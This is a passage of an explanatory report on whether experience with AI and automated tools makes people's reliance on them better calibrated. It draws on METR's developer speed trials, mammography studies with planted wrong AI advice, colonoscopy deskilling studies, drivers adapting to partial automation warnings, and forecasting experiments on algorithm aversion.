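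Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would save 5 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four, for a true average saving of 27 percent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 5 percent. A fair coin flip doesn't prevent this error, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

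This argument assumes that developers held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. It depends only on their sense of which tasks AI would help with more than others, which held up fairly well in 2025, even though developers in the first trial were badly wrong about AI's benefits.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it really was, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their recorded times hard to interpret. For these reasons, Becker and colleagues consider the new data only very weak evidence about how much faster developers had become.

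The larger gain among the returning developers doesn't show that experience helped, because the two groups' intervals overlap almost entirely and the returning group consists of ten people who chose to come back. METR also doesn't separate the groups by hours of AI use, and a new recruit may have used agents for longer than someone from the first trial. The change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup doesn't show that experience helped either, because the tools improved while the developers were gaining practice.

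The developers who refused to work without AI were turning down paid work of their own choosing. This is a strong sign that they relied on AI but a weaker sign that they trusted it, because they had other reasons to refuse. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept the restriction, and some also wanted to avoid tedium. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers can dislike working without AI without having an accurate idea of how often it goes wrong.

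The tasks that developers held back seem to be ones they had come to delegate to AI so completely that doing them by hand no longer seemed reasonable. Once developers stop doing such work themselves, they also stop learning how long it takes without AI, which they need to know to judge how much time AI saves.

### Speed, effort and value

Developers may have good reasons to use a tool that makes them slower. After the first trial, 69 percent of the participants kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed was the only reason. One developer said that working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with AI or alone, those with AI did not finish significantly faster, but they rated their mental effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale.

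That could make the reliance reasonable, depending on what the developer wants from the tool, but the belief is still incorrect because METR asked specifically about time. It may explain the mistake if people assume that easier work takes less time.

In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), how mentally demanding respondents found working with coding agents was almost unrelated to how many hours they said they saved (a correlation of 0.11). One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Respondents often used agents for work they would otherwise have put off, or in unfamiliar code. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

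When AI changes which tasks people do, a large and real gain in speed can overstate the benefit. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart-filled web page in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The work is ten times as fast, but if the researcher would have been willing to spend only two hours on the page, the hour with AI produced about two hours' worth of value. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they choose once they have AI, and the gain in value. The gain on the tasks they choose with AI can greatly exceed the gain in value.

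This can't explain the mistake in the 2025 trial, because the developers had listed their tasks before the coin flip, but it does apply to ordinary surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median respondent also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was recording its slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their results don't contradict each other, but the survey can't confirm that the earlier gain was real.

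Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may well have been better at using the tools, just as long-standing Claude users had more successful conversations. But they may also have been more prone to overestimate their gains, or more likely to have kept using AI because they thought it helped. The survey includes no measure of output to check their answers against. However, METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains.

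### Newer trials measure only part of the question

METR wrote in May 2026 that its own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had collected self-reports and experimental results on the same measure from the same people. The newer experiments described below avoid some of that trial's problems, but none of them tests whether developers with more AI tool experience have more accurate beliefs.

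*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Figma Make, which turns written instructions into designs. People with access to it finished their tasks in 27 percent less time, a saving of about 15 minutes. Most measures of their experience with AI had no significant relation to how quickly they worked or whether they finished. This result concerns speed on design tasks and doesn't show whether experienced participants judged their time savings more accurately.

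METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Under this design, participants couldn't hold back a favourite task and didn't have to work without AI. However, it measures only how much better one model is than the other, not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

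A trial that combined these methods could ask developers with different amounts of tool experience to forecast their times, assign the same tasks with and without AI, and compare the errors in their forecasts. It would still need enough people willing to work without AI, and it would need to ask what they already knew about earlier trials. In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 result and adjusted their estimates towards the truth, though they may have overcorrected or simply done different work. If METR is right, reading about measured results improved the staff's calibration more than using the tools improved the calibration of the developers in the trial.

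## Clinicians, drivers and forecasters who work with automated systems

Studies of developers rarely record both when a tool was wrong and what people did with its output. This is easier in radiology, where researchers can attach wrong suggestions to scans whose correct readings they already know. Other researchers have filmed drivers, or counted what doctors found, as people got used to an automated system over weeks and months.

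### Radiologists and planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, which describes how suspicious the image looks and guides follow-up. There was no real AI, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

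| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Wrong advice reduced accuracy in every group, but least in the very experienced group. This difference reflects professional experience rather than experience with the tool, because nobody could have used the sham system before and all three groups had the same ten-mammogram introduction to it.

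The percentages nearly give the two acceptance rates needed to measure calibration. When the advice was right, a correct rating meant agreeing with it, so every group accepted about 80 percent of right advice. When the advice was wrong, an incorrect rating could mean following it or choosing another incorrect category, so the inexperienced group accepted at most 80.2 percent of wrong advice, the middle group 75.2 percent and the very experienced group 54.5 percent. The very experienced group therefore accepted right advice at least 27.8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, while the inexperienced group may not have distinguished between the two at all.

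The less experienced radiologists would even have done better by copying. If the percentages describe the 40 test mammograms, of which 28 came with right advice, the inexperienced group rated about 62 percent correctly, the middle group 64 percent and the very experienced 71 percent. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. The first two groups lost more by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice, so they under-relied and over-relied in the same sitting. (This counts all mistakes equally, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unneeded follow-up.)

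The veterans may have resisted because they were warier of the machine, or because they would have read those 12 mammograms better anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* helps to separate these explanations because it tested readers on brain scans both with and without AI. Some scans showed something harmless that the AI wrongly marked as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 63.3 percent of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0 to 46.7 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent. All three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI, so better unaided reading can't explain why the most experienced readers did no worse with it. However, each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

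Both studies found that experience protected people against false alarms. In the mammography experiment, when the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group's bias towards it averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Advice that overlooks a cancer may be harder to resist because it gives the reader nothing to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers detected 71 percent of cancers overall but 39 percent of those the AI had missed, and looked at those images less. At least some of the errors therefore came from not searching, which knowing more about tumours would not prevent.

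How much reliance researchers find also depends on what they count as reliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists changed the patient's treatment plan to fit a mistaken AI estimate in 19.4 percent of the cases where they had categorised the mammogram correctly. If the study had recorded only the category, it would have counted the trainees as having resisted the AI's mistake in those cases.

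Dratsch's radiologists had some reason to expect too much of the tool, because it gave ten right answers in a row when they were introduced to it. A tool that is right 70 percent of the time would do that only about 3 percent of the time. A developer who tries an agent on easy jobs before giving it hard ones is in much the same position. The experiment shows how people respond when a tool proves worse than its introduction suggested, but not whether they would have adjusted after a year of using it and learning how the cases turned out.

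### Endoscopists before and after AI

Using a tool for longer may also change how well people do without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on it was active only on some days.

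| Period | AI | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | not installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the markings and searched less hard when there were none.

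If people become worse at working unaided, more reliance on a tool is warranted, because a less capable tool can now outperform them. The Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate with AI was about 3 percentage points lower than their unaided rate before the system arrived, but about 3 points higher than their unaided rate afterwards. Either difference could be chance. If both are real, the doctors would have had no reason to rely on the system in the autumn but a good reason by the spring, because their own skill had declined while the system had not improved. The same could happen to a developer who no longer debugs by hand, and a calibration test that compared the tool with the developer's current ability would not detect the decline.

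However, it is unclear whether AI caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The extra patients came from waiting lists after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and they may have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, makes a similar objection and adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

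The results with AI switched on give these objections some support. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the system had helped that much in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4 percent, but it was 25.3 percent. Something may have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or this system may not have helped much in the first place.

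Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest beforehand, which would happen if those centres had had an unusually good autumn. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, which would have helped to show whether this explained the fall.

Even a real drop need not mean worse care. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may practise less at spotting growths and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel wall. The doctors in Poland found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.063 per examination against 0.062), but these are rare enough that a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. Replying to their critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

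Two other studies tested the hypothesis over longer periods. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
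|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no detectable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was detectably better or worse after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjusting for differences between patients. The corresponding estimate from Poland was 0.70, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

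Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of vigilance might last only while people expect to have the tool again soon, which would make it a matter of habit more than skill, as Osmani suspected. The Norwegian study also ignored growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that a less vigilant doctor misses. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

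*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea that doctors' skills decline while AI is in use. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors had AI for some patients and not for others, much as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at detection beforehand. However, three years is again long enough for other learning to hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make deskilling a reasonable worry for developers, but they don't establish it even for endoscopists.

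None of these studies recorded whether doctors became better at telling the AI's correct marks from its incorrect ones. Unlike the mammography experiment, they followed doctors' experience with the tools over time, but they measured how that experience affected the doctors' own detection rates.

### Drivers who learned the warnings

Partly automated cars steer within the lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have filmed people as they got used to such cars. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) defined disengagement as handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. According to the corrected figures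 in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start. They were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger trial with the same model of car. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) gives the main results for its 29 drivers, who fell into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the trial. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation than without it. In the first two groups, this increased in the second half of the month. The third group, whom the researchers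 had chosen because they drove a lot on highways, did not change, but they were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. Growing familiarity therefore explains only some of the distraction, since some people relied on the car heavily from the first week.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied fourteen people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with its Autopilot system for a month. If the car's sensors didn't detect force on the steering wheel, the car showed a silent visual reminder. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

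| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers triggered more reminders as the month went on but let far fewer of them escalate. The share of warning sequences that went past the first reminder fell from 4.6 percent in the first week to 0.8 percent in the last. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts overall. Judged only by escalated warnings, the drivers would seem to have become more attentive.

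The video suggests otherwise. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than before. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car gave a strong warning. These figures cover only the moments around reminders, so they don't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. The drivers were also getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot.

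The drivers kept responding to the warnings, whereas the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The drivers had a reason to respond, since ignoring a warning could lose them Autopilot for the rest of the trip, while approving a bad command in a sandbox had no consequences for the testers. But a response to a warning is a poor sign of attention if a nudge of the knee is enough, and the researchers saw drivers use knees and other body parts 126 times. A developer who has learned to press "approve" quickly to keep the agent working has a similar skill.

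The drivers relied on Autopilot too much according to the rules for using it, which require attention at all times. Nobody knows whether they relied on it too much judging by results. The researchers did not count how often the car steered badly, or how often a distracted driver would have been too late to correct it. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. More frequent but shorter lapses could be less dangerous than a few long ones, up to the point where they come so close together that the driver is hardly paying attention in between.

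### Forecasters who gave up on a better model

Radiologists and drivers mostly erred by relying too much on automation. Experience can also lead people to rely on it too little, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, participants chose whether to tie their bonus to the forecasts of a statistical model or to those of a human, sometimes themselves. Some of the forecasts were about how well business students would do. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts and how they turned out, while others saw the human's, both or neither.

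People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human, although it was the better forecaster. Part of the reason was that people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. Here, experience with the tool reduced warranted reliance on it, at least over the short time that an experiment lasts.

These people may have correctly learned that the model was often wrong. Their mistake was to judge it against perfection instead of against the alternative, which was worse. A developer who gives up on an agent after three bad changes in ten makes the same mistake if their own first drafts fail just as often. But participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole series, so the experiments didn't test whether people could identify which forecasts the model would get wrong.

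In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust a model's forecasts. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its answers, even slightly, and this made their forecasts better. They were also more likely to choose a model again afterwards. Developers may likewise accept an agent because editing the code it writes gives them some control, whether or not their edits improve anything.

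The other remedy is more experience with feedback and incentives. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (2021), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked people to predict 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. An algorithm was right 70 percent of the time, and people's own guesses were right about half the time. Participants learned the outcome after every round and earned more for being right. Over the 40 rounds, they became better at estimating their own success and less averse to the algorithm.

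With those success rates, about a quarter of people would, by luck alone, see the algorithm do no better than they did over ten rounds. Over 40 rounds, only about one in 25 would. Somebody who judges a tool by its first ten results will therefore quite often reach the wrong verdict even though the feedback is accurate, and if they then stop using the tool, they won't see the later results that might correct their mistake.

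Clinicians may avoid tools for similar reasons, though the evidence is thinner. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists both rejecting algorithms and relying on them too much as hazards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may have gained nothing from AI partly because they were less keen on it, and mention that false markings can be exhausting. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist says that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software and may distrust newer AI because of it. This is only one person's impression, but developers who judge new agents by old ones could make the same mistake.

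### What users find out, and when

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition include quick and clear feedback, and the domains differ considerably in how much they provide. The table compares what people in each domain would ordinarily find out. The forecasting entry describes experiments like the one by Filiz and colleagues, because real forecasters may wait years for an outcome.

| Work | Errors that show soon | Errors that show late or never | How often users learn of an error |
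|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | False alarms, once further tests come back clear | Missed cancers, perhaps at a later screening or in another clinic | Fairly often for false alarms, rarely for misses |
| Colonoscopy | Marks on healthy tissue, which the doctor can inspect at once | Overlooked growths, perhaps years later as cancer | Often for false marks, rarely for overlooked growths |
| Partly automated driving | Bad steering or braking, within seconds | Lapses of attention that happened to do no harm | Rarely, if the system seldom fails |
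| Forecasting experiments | Every wrong forecast | None | After every round |
| Coding with AI | Code that won't compile or fails a test | Security holes and code that is hard to maintain | Often for the first kind, rarely for the second |

In both kinds of medical work, false alarms are discovered much sooner than misses. That may be part of why experienced radiologists resist false alarms, since over a career they learn which suspicious shapes turn out to be nothing. They learn much less from misses. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, an AI system overlooks one cancer in six, and a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year. The system will overlook about five cancers a year in those mammograms, and the radiologist will learn about most of them long afterwards, if at all. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, radiologists met 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. Fitting years' worth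 of errors into one sitting makes it easy to measure how people respond to them, but hard to tell what people would have learned from the same errors at the rate they occur in ordinary work.

Drivers get quick and frequent feedback, but it is mostly unrelated to how well the automation drives. The Tesla drivers received 3,858 warnings in 12,161 miles, or about one every three miles. If Autopilot made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles, all 14 drivers together would have met about one in the whole month. The warnings were also an unclear guide to the drivers' own conduct, because in about half of the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough. So drivers learned, quickly and rather well, how to satisfy the sensor. Permission prompts could teach developers a similar lesson, since they also appear many times a day and show when the agent needs permission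 rather than when it is wrong.

Forecasting experiments come closest to ideal conditions, but even there people first drew the wrong conclusion, and seeing the model's errors was not enough to correct it. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, people also kept learning how often they were right themselves, so they could compare their own accuracy with the model's. People usually don't get that information about themselves in ordinary work. Endoscopists who use AI don't see what they would have found without it, and developers don't see how long a task would have taken them by hand.

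Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit doctors' results with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work with the system off. This would keep unaided skills in use and show when relying on AI had stopped being worthwhile or had become necessary. Software teams could do the same by setting aside a random share of tasks to do without AI, then comparing the time taken and the faults found later with those for AI-assisted tasks. Some work would be slower, which many of METR's recruits were unwilling to accept even when they were paid.
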